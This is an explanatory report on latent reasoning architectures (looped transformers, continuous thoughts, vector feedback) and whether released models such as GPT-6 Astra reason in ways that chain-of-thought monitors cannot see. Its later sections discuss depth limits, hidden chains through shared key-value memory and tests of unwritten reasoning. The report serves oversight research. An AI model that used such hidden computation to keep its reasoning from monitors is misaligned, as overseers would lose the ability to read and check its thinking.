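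*Compbdt*, a paper about software for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 methods for calculating an interval for such a ratio, in which the best method also added 0.5. But *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* warns that results can be quite sensitive to the amount added, especially in small samples.

| Signal | Adopted designs with it | Unadopted designs with it | Ratio if present (rough 95% interval) | Ratio if absent |
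|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at equal computation | 2 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 7.9 (0.4–141) | 0.67 |
| Reproduced recipe | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 1.9 (0.9–4.3) | 0.36 |
| Parallel training | 5 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 1.9 (0.9–4.3) | 0.36 |
| Library support | 4 of 6 | 3 of 10 | 2.0 (0.7–5.6) | 0.52 |
| Removes a bottleneck | 6 of 6 | 9 of 10 | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) | 0.52 |

Every interval includes 1, the value at which a signal carries no information. The largest ratio, 7.9, is also the most fragile. It would fall to 2.6 if linear attention were credited with the xLSTM result, which came after the two-year window ended.

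An estimated 39 percent of designs ever become standard, so a new design starts with odds of 0.39/0.61, or 0.64. If other groups have reproduced its recipe, the likelihood ratio is (5.5/7)/(4.5/11), or 1.92, which raises the odds to 0.64 × 1.92 = 1.23 and the probability to 1.23/2.23, or 55 percent. If they have not, the likelihood ratio is 0.36, which lowers the odds to 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23 and the probability to 19 percent.

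The 55 percent matches the table, where five of the nine designs with a reproduced recipe became standard. The formula is more useful when the starting probability comes from outside the table. For example, a reproduced recipe would raise a 10 percent chance to 18 percent.

That last step is risky for an older proposal, though, because slow takeovers may not show the same signals as fast ones. Mixture of experts, the only design that became standard more than two years after its competitive result, had neither a reproduced recipe nor library support in its first two years.

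### Why the ratios can't be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios when a design has several signals may be misleading. For a reproduced recipe, parallel training and library support, the product is 1.92 × 1.92 × 2.02, or about 7.5, which would raise a 39 percent chance to 83 percent.

The table doesn't support that figure. Of the six designs with all three signals, three became standard (GANs, transformers and image diffusion models) and three did not (tokenizer-free, text diffusion and ternary-weight models). The likelihood ratio for the combination is (3.5/7)/(3.5/11), or 1.6, which gives a probability of 50 percent. Having all three signals is slightly weaker evidence than having any one of them, though with so few cases the difference means little.

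Multiplication is valid only if the three signals are independent among adopted designs and also among unadopted ones, and they clearly aren't. A design made of ordinary matrix multiplications is easier to copy, runs well on GPUs and needs no new library code, so the signals largely measure one property. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with efficiency gains. Multiplying the separate gains from each change since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

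A forecaster should therefore count those three signals as one. A lead at equal computation also depends partly on software, though it looks more independent. *Mamba* (2023) compared its design with two rival recurrent models, RWKV and RetNet, but lacked some of their results on longer texts because no efficient code for those models existed.

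## How latent reasoning works and why it is hard to train

Looped transformers and continuous thoughts would score differently on these signals. A looped transformer can process every token of a training text at once, but a model with continuous thoughts feeds its final vector into its next step, so it has to process the text one token at a time unless its developers find a way around that.

### What a token leaves out

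Feeding vectors back is attractive mainly because a written token carries so little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, while a final vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536. If a model gives "7" a probability of 55 percent and "8" 45 percent, then writes "7", the token itself doesn't show how close the choice was. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) gives this as a reason for feeding back the final vector, from which the model computes all the probabilities.

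The rest of the work isn't lost, because later tokens can still attend to the stored keys and values. But *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that whatever a block computes for one token is available only to higher blocks at later tokens, and that the top block's output is never stored. So a model that works something out near the top of its stack has to put the result into words or work it out again.

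Counting bits overstates the loss, though. Many of the numbers in a vector may be redundant or irrelevant to the next step. Someone doing long division needs the digits already on the page far more than a record of every digit they considered. Only experiments can show how much the extra information helps, and results so far suggest it helps modestly.

### How a loop works

The simplest looped transformer applies its whole stack of blocks, *F*, several times:

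*hᵢ* = *F*(*hᵢ₋₁*), for *i* = 1 to *r*,

where *h₀* holds the vectors for the input tokens and *r* is the number of passes.

The loop saves weights but not computation or working memory. Each pass produces its own keys and values, so Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 blocks twice, stores 44 sets for every token instead of 22. The developers report in *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) that sharing one set between the passes halved this memory but consistently gave smaller gains, so they kept both. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory. Processing the prompt in chunks let a computer with 32 GiB of memory handle 2.7 times as much text.

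Many other designs loop only the middle of the stack:

*e* = *P*(*x*)

*sᵢ* = *R*(*e*, *sᵢ₋₁*), for *i* = 1 to *r*

*p* = *C*(*sᵣ*).

The opening blocks *P* turn the tokens *x* into vectors *e*, the middle blocks *R* repeatedly update a state *s*, and the closing blocks *C* turn the final state into probabilities *p*. The middle blocks receive *e* again on every pass, so each update depends directly on the question.

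### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

The Universal Transformer applied one shared block repeatedly in 2018, but for years few researchers trained looped language models at any size. In early 2025, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues) presented Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Huginn has two opening blocks, four looped blocks and two closing blocks, so 32 passes through the loop take 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 block applications.

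They trained it on about 800 billion tokens, using a random number of passes that averaged about 32. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight passes, a shortcut called truncated backpropagation. The opening blocks still got a gradient at every training step because *e* enters on every pass.

The drawback of this shortcut is that the shared weights get no training signal about what they did in the earlier passes. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) reports earlier findings that, at a fixed training budget, truncation helped when the number of passes was also fixed. When researchers could choose the number, using fewer passes and backpropagating through all of them worked better.

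Huginn learned to use its loop. After 180 billion tokens it solved 9.0 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 1.8 percent for a version with a single pass. At the end of training it solved 34.8 percent with 32 passes and none with one pass. OLMo-2, an ordinary model with 7 billion weights trained on five times as many tokens, solved 61.9 percent.

It's less clear that Huginn reasons step by step inside the loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for intermediate results in its internal states during arithmetic and found little evidence of them. When the researchers discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning, extra passes through the loop didn't make up for the missing text.

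Ouro, from later in 2025, loops its entire stack four times. According to *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026), the version with 1.4 billion weights has 24 blocks and the one with 2.6 billion has 48, so they perform 96 and 192 block applications. Ouro can make a prediction after every pass, which lets researchers see what each pass adds. In tests for *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), predictions after the first pass were correct for nearly every question that needed one fact, but wrong for 42 percent (smaller model) and 35 percent (larger model) of those that required combining two. Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, has a router that sets how many passes each token gets.

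Training Ouro took 7.7 trillion tokens in several stages. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a simpler two-stage recipe that needs 310 billion tokens. The resulting model came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion weights on reasoning and reading comprehension, using the same computation per answer and 37 percent as many weights. But it took 1.4 times as much computation to train as the ordinary model.

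### Whether looping is worth the computation

That last comparison matters most to a developer, because a looped model with four passes does roughly four times the computation of an unlooped one with the same weights and so ought to be better. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that Ouro's larger version should compete with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion weights, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The Huginn figure is too high, because only about 1.5 billion of its weights are in the loop and the training program skips most of the backward computation. Geiping and colleagues put Huginn's training computation close to that of a 32-billion-weight transformer, which is still nine times Huginn's size.

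*SMELT* (2026) reviews which budgets earlier studies matched. Many of those studies, including those of Huginn and Ouro, gave the looped model extra computation. Schwethelm and colleagues did control for computation, using dense models and a fixed number of block applications. They found that *r* passes through a block were worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so two passes count as about 1.4 blocks and four as about 1.9. At equal computation, the looped model therefore performs worse than one with separate blocks.

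The deficit is smaller when each design can use its own best size. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a loop on three compute budgets, using the best model size and amount of text for each. Looped models that made two passes came within 0.008 of the ordinary models' prediction error, with 27 to 32 percent fewer weights outside the embeddings. In one case, a looped model given 8 percent more computation had lower error than the ordinary model.

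Mixture of experts offers a better way to offset the loop's extra computation, because a developer can add weights without adding much computation per token. One baseline in *SMELT* has 12 blocks, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per block. The looped version runs its middle six blocks twice, for 18 block applications. It uses narrower vectors of 1,056 numbers to offset the extra computation, and 288 experts per block to restore the weights lost by narrowing them. Computation per token, total weights, and stored keys and values are all within 4 percent of the baseline's.

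At this size, two passes lowered the prediction error from 1.9445 to 1.9257. The researchers then trained pairs of models with up to 54 billion weights outside the embeddings. The looped version had the lower error in every pair. They expressed its advantage as

saving = 1 − *C*(looped) / *C*(ordinary),

where *C* is the training computation each design needs to reach the same error. On curves fitted to the results, the saving was 6.8 to 10.0 percent at a budget of 10²⁰ operations and 14.7 to 18.0 percent at 10²¹, depending on how sparse the model was. A saving of 18 percent means that the ordinary model needs 22 percent more computation to catch up.

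This is the cleanest evidence for looping so far, but the margins of error are wide. The intervals around the savings at 10²¹ operations run from 8 to 28 percent. When the researchers extended the curves to 10²², some of the intervals reached zero. Their largest run used 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, and they say that predicting results at 10²⁵ would require training runs at that scale, about 4,500 times as large as their largest.

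Gao and colleagues matched training time instead. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights, of which 2 billion are active per token. They started from a design for a 30-billion-weight model with 48 blocks, halved the number of stored blocks and ran each one twice. This freed enough memory for each GPU to process twice as many texts at a time, which made training more efficient. They used the time saved to widen the model and add three blocks.

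Loopie therefore does about 42 percent more nominal computation per token than the 30-billion-weight model in the same training time. It trailed at first, moved ahead after roughly 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. That is an advantage for anyone paying for GPU time, but it depends on how well the software uses the hardware, and the comparison didn't hold computation equal. The loop also adds little depth here, since running 27 blocks twice gives 54 block applications instead of 48.

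Both teams settled on two passes. In *SMELT*, three and four passes gave errors of 1.9385 and 1.9360, which were lower than with no loop but higher than with two passes, because each extra pass forces the vectors to be narrower. Nanbeige's developers found that further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes the same pattern in models with 70 to 500 million weights. Each added pass helped less than the one before, and eventually more passes made the models worse. This was clearest in the smaller models, which the researchers tested with up to 32 passes.

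The best number of passes may depend on the model's design, however. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) modified the router and the connections between passes in a looped mixture of experts, and four passes then beat two and three at nearly equal computation. By contrast, *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) reports that looped models still trailed models with separate layers in language pretraining, though the trade-off was better for images.

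### Why extra passes make training unstable

A block that runs 12 times behaves like a very deep network whose layers share weights, so small distortions can build up with each pass. In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small six-block models with 6, 9 or 12 passes. Over the first 2,000 training steps, the nine-pass model usually had a higher error than the six-pass one despite doing more computation. With 12 passes, the error fell briefly and then stuck at a high level, while the model's vectors kept growing.

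They fixed this by giving every block access to the previous pass's result, but only as the query in its attention part. The output is an average of value vectors, and the query only determines which ones to mix, so a growing query can't directly inflate the result. With this change, 12 passes were stable in models with 127 million and 318 million weights.

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced the growth to a specific part of the update. They wrote each pass as

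*hₜ₊₁* = *A* · *hₜ* + *B* · *e* + *R*(*hₜ*, *e*).

Here *A* sets how much of the old state carries over, *B* sets how much of the input enters, and *R* is everything else the blocks do. As in the simple deep equilibrium example, if *A* is a single number, a value above 1 makes the state grow with every pass, while a value between 0 and 1 lets it settle. When the state is a vector, *A* is a matrix, and the same threshold applies to its largest growth factor. The learned factor was 1 or more in the runs that failed and below 1 in the stable runs.

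This analysis leaves out *R*, which is most of the network, so it could easily have missed the real cause. But the fix based on it works well. Parcae builds *A* from numbers of the form exp(−*a*), with *a* always positive, so every factor lies between 0 and 1. An unmodified looped model trained at a learning rate of 0.0002 but diverged at 0.0004. Extra normalization raised the limit to 0.0004, while Parcae trained at all five rates tested, up to 0.001. The largest Parcae model has 1.3 billion weights.

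*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training adjusts the shared weights. If seven separate blocks each get an adjustment that shifts the output by one unit, the total shift is seven units. If one block runs seven times, its weights get the sum of seven adjustments, and all seven passes use that sum, so the output can shift by 49 units. This is the worst case, in which every pass pushes the weights in the same direction. If the passes push in unrelated directions, the looped network behaves much like an ordinary one.

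DeepLoop guards against the worst case with two numbers that depend on the total number of block applications, *N*:

*α* = √(2*N*) and *β* = 1/√(8*N*).

The model multiplies its running total by *α* before adding a block's output, and training starts with the block's main weights scaled down by *β*. For 12 blocks and seven passes, *N* is 84, *α* is about 13 and *β* is about 0.04. In models the size of GPT-2 small and medium, DeepLoop lowered the prediction error by 0.015 to 0.028 with three, five and seven passes, and made almost no difference with one pass. Li and colleagues trained each version only once.

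Their comparison model, a standard looped transformer, kept improving up to seven passes through 24 blocks, or 168 block applications. Fu and colleagues' model failed at 72, so the number of passes alone evidently doesn't determine when training breaks down.

Small tests may not reveal that a large training run will fail. Geiping and colleagues found that every normalization scheme they tried worked in small models, but their first two large runs failed. In one, the vectors for all tokens in a text became almost identical. In the other, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous pass, so it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one. The third run succeeded after they restored some normalization steps and lowered the learning rate.

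### Continuous thoughts and the loss of parallel training

A continuous thought takes the place of a token's embedding, the vector that normally represents the token at the input to the model's first layer. Continuous thoughts are hard to train because nobody has examples of correct ones for a model to imitate. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024, trains the model in stages without such examples. The model first learns from written solutions. The training program then replaces the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts. In the next stage it replaces the first two steps, and so on. It scores the model only on predicting the remaining text, so the model has to produce vectors that make that text easier to predict.

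GPT-2 trained with Coconut solved 34.1 percent of GSM8K, but only 14.4 percent when the training skipped the stages. The same model solved 16.5 percent when it answered immediately and 42.9 percent with a written chain of thought. On ProsQA, a logic test that requires searching through many possible paths, Coconut with staged training scored 97.0 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning.

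The ProsQA result is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts than it looks. A baseline that also removed the written steps gradually, but put no vectors in their place, scored 98.2 percent on ProsQA and 30.0 percent on GSM8K. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the gradual removal.

Coconut has also done badly in larger models. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied it to a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. The model solved 61.2 percent of MATH500, a set of harder math problems, compared with 83.8 percent after ordinary training on written solutions. They were comparing Coconut with their own method, so they may not have tuned it carefully, but the gap is large.

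Latent reasoning is also slow to train. In ordinary training, the program has the whole text in advance and each position's input is just its token, so it can run the first block on every position at once, then the second, and so on. With 24 blocks, that takes 24 rounds, however long the text is. If each input includes the final vector from the position before, the program can't start on the second token until the first has gone through all 24 blocks. A text of 8,192 tokens then takes 24 × 8,192 = 196,608 rounds, with most of the GPU idle during each.

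A looped transformer doesn't have this problem. Its second pass needs the results of the first, but each pass processes the whole text in parallel. Coconut does have the problem, but reduces it by using only a few continuous thoughts per question. This is practical for fine-tuning on short solutions, but pretraining on trillions of tokens with a thought at every position wouldn't be.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

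Wang and colleagues' design, from August 2026, does use a vector at every position. The model still writes a token each time, but its next input combines the token's embedding *e* with the previous final vector *h*:

input = (*W₁* · *h*) × σ(*W₂* · *e*).

The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, so the token acts as a set of gates on the vector. *W₁* and *W₂* are learned matrices, and the multiplication outside the brackets is entry by entry. The extra computation is less than 1 percent of that in a forward pass.

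Training approximates the feedback with a few complete passes over the text, each of which processes all positions in parallel. The first is an ordinary forward pass. Each later pass shifts the final vectors from the previous pass one position to the right, combines them with the tokens and runs the layers again. With *k* passes, training covers chains of feedback across *k* − 1 tokens.

Real answers are much longer than that, so the feedback has to stay stable far beyond the length used in training. When a quarter of the training batches used two passes and the rest used one, the model became unstable over longer chains. Switching 3 percent of the batches to three passes fixed this, and the error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. A similar check ran to 1,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough, and they report that training sometimes failed when they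 tried to reduce computation further.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on up to 400 billion tokens. When 75 percent of batches use one pass, 22 percent use two and 3 percent use three, training takes about 1.28 times as much compute as usual. The table compares that version with ordinary transformers after further training to follow instructions. The second column shows the same model with its feedback turned off.

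| Test | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 47.2 | 46.5 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.6 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

Turning the feedback on added three points on GSM8K and almost nothing elsewhere. Reading the prompt twice raised all four scores, including MATH-500 to 48.4, but it also adds computation unrelated to richer feedback between written tokens. The comparison also lacked an ordinary model with exactly 1.28 times the computation. In these results, the information that tokens leave out seems to help a little.

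The design also matters for the forecast because information can travel from vector to vector without passing through the text, even though the model writes a token at every step and so looks like an ordinary language model from outside. A model of this design with GPT-3's depth would reach Arike's limit within 25 tokens. It would still write a chain of thought, but it would also have a hidden one of the same length.

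### Reinforcement learning without token probabilities

Current models learn much of their reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, the training program scores them, and the weights change to make the better attempts more likely. Standard methods calculate this ratio for every token:

ratio = probability under the new weights / probability under the weights that wrote it.

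A continuous thought has no such probability, because the model doesn't choose it from a list.

Zou and colleagues solved this for their hybrid agents, which switch between text and continuous thoughts. The agent writes a special token to enter latent mode, and a small added network converts each final vector into a suitable input. Each continuous thought is determined by everything before it, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its written tokens. During training, the program records the vectors from each attempt, feeds them back unchanged and recalculates the probabilities of the text.

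This makes standard methods usable, but because the program treats the recorded vectors as fixed, no gradient flows through them to the steps that produced them. The vectors can still change, because the same weights produce both vectors and text, but training provides no direct signal about which vector would have been better. Wang and colleagues write out the missing part of the gradient for their own design. It contains a product with one factor per step, the same kind of product that made recurrent networks hard to train. They propose recovering some of the missing gradient with a few parallel passes but haven't tested that in reinforcement learning.

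The hybrid agents needed preparatory training before reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues first taught the model when to switch modes, then trained the added network to predict the embedding of the written token that each thought replaced. After this, the 14-billion-weight model scored 73.8 percent on MATH500. They then trained it on its own vectors, using two parallel passes much as the full-bandwidth transformer does. This raised the score to 84.2 percent, about the same as with ordinary training on text.

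After reinforcement learning, the agents did better than text-only versions trained with the same budget. The hybrid with 8 billion weights scored 43.7 percent on GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, against 38.8 percent for the best text-only method. On WebWalker, which involves navigating websites, it scored 42.5 percent against 32.0. Its lead on MATH500 was only 84.6 to 82.8, well within the margin of error. Across model sizes, the agents also needed 35 to 54 percent fewer generation steps.

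In one check, the researchers replaced every continuous thought with the embedding of the nearest token, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by only two points in the 8-billion-weight model and one point in the larger one. Substituting vectors from a different problem cut accuracy by about 40 points. So the agent depends on its continuous thoughts, but an ordinary token can carry nearly all of what each one contains.

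That result may not apply to other designs. Zou and colleagues trained the vectors to resemble token embeddings, which is also why people can read them as rough text. Without that constraint, vectors might hold more information but would probably be harder to train and to read.

### Which obstacles remain

Developers can add either form to an existing model, which avoids the expense of training a new one. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) added loops to Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion weights and improved scores on every reported benchmark at the three larger sizes. Three passes gave the best trade-off, with twice the computation. Nanbeige's developers also tried converting a finished model, but found that training with the loop from the start worked significantly better.

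| Obstacle | Looped transformers | Continuous thoughts and vector feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Training in parallel | Never a problem across tokens | Approximate solution at 1 billion weights and 400 billion tokens |
| Stability | Two passes work at 20 billion weights, and 32 passes at 3.5 billion | Stable over long chains at 1 billion weights, for reasons not yet understood |
| Reinforcement learning | Standard methods work | Works at up to 14 billion weights, without a gradient through the vectors |
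| Equal training computation | Two passes win in mixtures of experts with up to 54 billion weights, on small budgets | No exact comparison |
| Memory while writing | Grows with each pass unless passes share keys and values, which can reduce quality | Little or no increase per step |

The main remaining doubt about looped transformers with two passes is whether a saving of 7 to 18 percent will hold in training runs thousands of times larger. Continuous thoughts are further behind. The full-bandwidth transformer was pretrained at a useful scale, without reinforcement learning. The hybrid agents were trained with reinforcement learning, starting from models that someone else had pretrained on text.

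## Latent reasoning in released models by December 2026

Looping has already moved from research papers into released models. Several open models use it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly does too, although OpenAI has never said so directly.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The claim comes from The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development told the publication that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for looping. Arike (2026), in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, reports that the article also compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's and said OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design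 of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, writes that the loop covers only part of the model.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to this post. Kahn reported that Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about the architecture later.

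The loop is reported but not confirmed. Raschka considers it "highly likely", partly because looping had done well in published research. But he points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with no loop and twice as many ordinary blocks. He attributes most of Astra's performance to better training methods and data.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the number of passes. Raschka doesn't give one, and Arike guesses three or four because he thinks Astra's stored stack is probably somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but if GPT-4 had 100 blocks, Pachocki's statement would mean that Astra could run up to 200 blocks per token, counting repeats. A stack of 50 blocks could then run four times, one of 66 blocks three times, and one of 100 blocks twice.

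If only part of the stack loops, more passes fit. With 60 stored blocks, of which 20 loop, the limit is

40 + 20 × *r* ≤ 200,

which allows eight passes. Three or four is a sensible guess, but the statement limits total depth and says little about the number of passes.

### How people reacted

Before Pachocki's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

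Greenblatt welcomed the figure for depth but noted that it could describe an adjustable setting that is currently low. That concern is reasonable because some looped models have such a setting. Raschka explains that whoever runs Huginn can choose 8, 32 or 64 passes. Huginn's score on a test of everyday reasoning mostly levels off after about eight passes, while its math and coding scores benefit from more. Other looped models become unpredictable when they run more passes than they had in training, according to a literature summary that Arike generated with an AI model. OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra is like Huginn or like these other models.

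Arike was partly reassured, and he agrees that running 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than running 64 layers once. Some press coverage also made the change sound larger than it is. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as a reasoning model that can write a long chain of thought before responding.

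### What Astra does without writing

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't mention looping. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

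The most relevant evidence is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI includes in the system card. The institute had models answer competition math problems without a chain of thought, then estimated the difficulty, in minutes, at which each model succeeds half the time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes, 8.6 times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

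Could a loop explain a jump that large? Arike cites experiments on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled this measure. A factor of 8.6 is about 3.1 doublings, so the rule implies

1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3

times as many layers. Astra could be 2.3 times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4, if Sol is the shallower of the two older models. But this is weak evidence for a loop. Arike warns that the experiments had several confounders, and he expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Better training could also produce the same jump with no extra depth.

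A second test supports the same conclusion. In *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, Maarten Baert gave models long random chains of arithmetic in which each step needs earlier results, and let them write only the final number. Measured by the length at which each model succeeded half the time, Astra could solve chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol could and about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. Baert then found that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long chain without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions designed to prevent this, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

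Astra can evidently do much more between written tokens than earlier OpenAI models. Neither test shows whether this comes from a loop, a deeper stack or better use of the same depth.

### The depth scale

By Roger's method, each block application counts as four serial operations, so a partly looped model performs

4 × (blocks that run once + *r* × blocks that loop)

operations per token, where *r* is the number of passes.

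The table gives the formula's results for the looped models whose structure is public and compares them with Arike's limit of 10,000 operations. For Astra, it uses the greatest depth consistent with Pachocki's statement, assuming that GPT-4 was about as deep as GPT-3.

| Model | Block applications per token | Serial operations | Share of Arike's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, two passes | 44 | 176 | 2% |
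| Loopie, two passes | 54 | 216 | 2% |
| GLM-5.4, 28 of 78 blocks twice | 106 | 424 | 4% |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 132 | 528 | 5% |
| Ouro (2.6 billion weights), four passes | 192 | 768 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, upper limit | about 200 | about 800 | 8% |
| Huginn, 64 passes | 260 | 1,040 | 10% |

Treating the router in a mixture of experts as one more operation would raise those models' figures by a quarter, which changes little.

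A model as deep as GPT-3 would reach Arike's limit after 25 passes and Roger's limit of 100,000 operations after 250, but models with small loops would need far more passes. Nanbeige would reach Arike's limit after 114 passes. Huginn loops only four blocks, so each pass adds 16 operations, and it would reach Arike's limit after 624 passes and Roger's after 6,249.

Astra's depth is small on this scale but could still be a large change by historical standards. Sheffield and colleagues found no significant growth in the depth of open models over recent years. They estimate that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

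### Depth per token or per answer

The table assumes that each token's hidden computation starts from scratch, apart from what it reads from earlier tokens at the same or a lower level. Baert points out that some looped models break this assumption to save memory.

Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but can store keys and values for only five. Pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, pass 7 overwrites pass 2, and so on. The next token's first pass then reads what the previous token's sixth pass stored. It can carry that result forward to its own sixth pass, which the following token reads in turn. The hidden chain therefore grows by five passes with every token, although each token gets only ten.

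With a loop the size of Huginn's, five passes take 80 operations, so a hidden chain would cross Arike's limit after 125 tokens. The model would write a token at every step, but the chain would never have to pass through the text. The Huginn paper describes this kind of memory sharing as an option and notes that it makes the computation deeper than the passes alone would.

Pachocki didn't say whether his figure refers to one token or a whole answer, or how Astra stores its keys and values. He probably meant to rule out hidden chains of this kind, since he offered the figure as reassurance about monitoring. A commenter on Baert's post went further, arguing that OpenAI's statements would be close to lies if Astra shared memory this way. Such sharing is therefore unlikely, but OpenAI could settle the question by saying how the memory works.

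### Are the limits too high?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to using a depth limit to draw this line. According to Arike, Irving asked experts in circuit complexity what such a limit can guarantee, and they have so far answered that it guarantees little unless it is very low. Irving calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound". Arike takes this to mean hundreds of layers rather than serial operations, since ordinary models already exceed 100 serial operations.

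The mathematics supports Irving's general point. A circuit of two-input gates needs only 20 layers to combine a million inputs, and each operation Roger counts is a whole matrix multiplication, so a model can do a great deal of computation in a few hundred of them.

Lowering the limit would reclassify few models. Only Huginn with 64 passes would exceed a limit of 1,000 operations. A limit of 500 would also include Huginn with 32 passes, Ouro and possibly Astra. But GPT-3, a 2020 model not generally considered a latent reasoner, performs about 400, so any limit low enough to include Astra would come close to including GPT-3 as well. Irving's objection is a good reason not to treat 10,000 operations as a safety margin, but it doesn't show that Astra belongs to a new category.

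### Other developers

GLM-5.4 is the clearest confirmed case among large models, because its published specifications show which layers run twice. Nanbeige4.2-3B, Ouro and Huginn are also confirmed, but they are small.

Sheffield and colleagues single out two released models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3, as unusually deep for their number of layers, for reasons other than looping. They attribute DeepSeek's figure to a flaw in their measure, which counts long sequences of very small calculations as serious reasoning. They find Kimi K3's form of linear attention somewhat concerning because it carries a hidden memory from token to token. The increase in depth is still moderate, because the same result can be computed in parallel, with depth that grows only slowly with the length of the text.

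Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma is harder to judge. Sheffield and colleagues class it as having high hidden depth because it passes vectors as well as tokens from one revision to the next. If those vectors are unreadable, the increase of up to 28.6 times mentioned earlier would be enough to take a model as deep as GPT-3 past Arike's limit. But Google DeepMind's researchers report that they can often work out what the vectors contain, and DiffusionGemma isn't one of the company's leading models.

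The looped Qwen models described earlier were existing models modified for a research paper, so they aren't evidence of what Alibaba uses in its own releases.

A commenter on Arike's post recalled people suggesting in April and May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was looped, partly because its score had jumped on a test of following paths through a network. The commenter didn't know whether anyone had since confirmed or refuted this. A jump on one test is poor evidence, for the same reason that Astra's math results are.

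Anthropic and Google publish so little about their architectures that their silence about looping isn't evidence that Claude and Gemini don't loop. The same caution applies to Grok. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, may not have the same structure as the September model.

### Scoring the three outcomes

**Looped transformers with a few passes have partly met the conditions for becoming standard.** One leading closed model reportedly uses looping, and one large open model certainly does. Both developers' models still write chains of thought. Two models are far from a majority. The one-year condition also rules out a full score for now, because looping couldn't count as standard before September 2027 even if most developers had switched on the day Astra was released.

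**The condition that leading models reason through very long hidden chains is unmet.** Even if Astra is as deep as Pachocki's statement allows, it would have to be more than 12 times deeper to reach Arike's limit and 125 times deeper to reach Roger's. This score would change if OpenAI disclosed that hidden results pass from token to token in the way Baert describes, and it could change if another developer's undisclosed model turned out to work that way.

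**Latent reasoning has not replaced the written chain of thought.** Astra still needs text for long problems. For one test, OpenAI selected math problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve. The AI Security Institute found that Astra writes more tersely than its predecessors and uses more unclear phrases, but that people can generally follow it.

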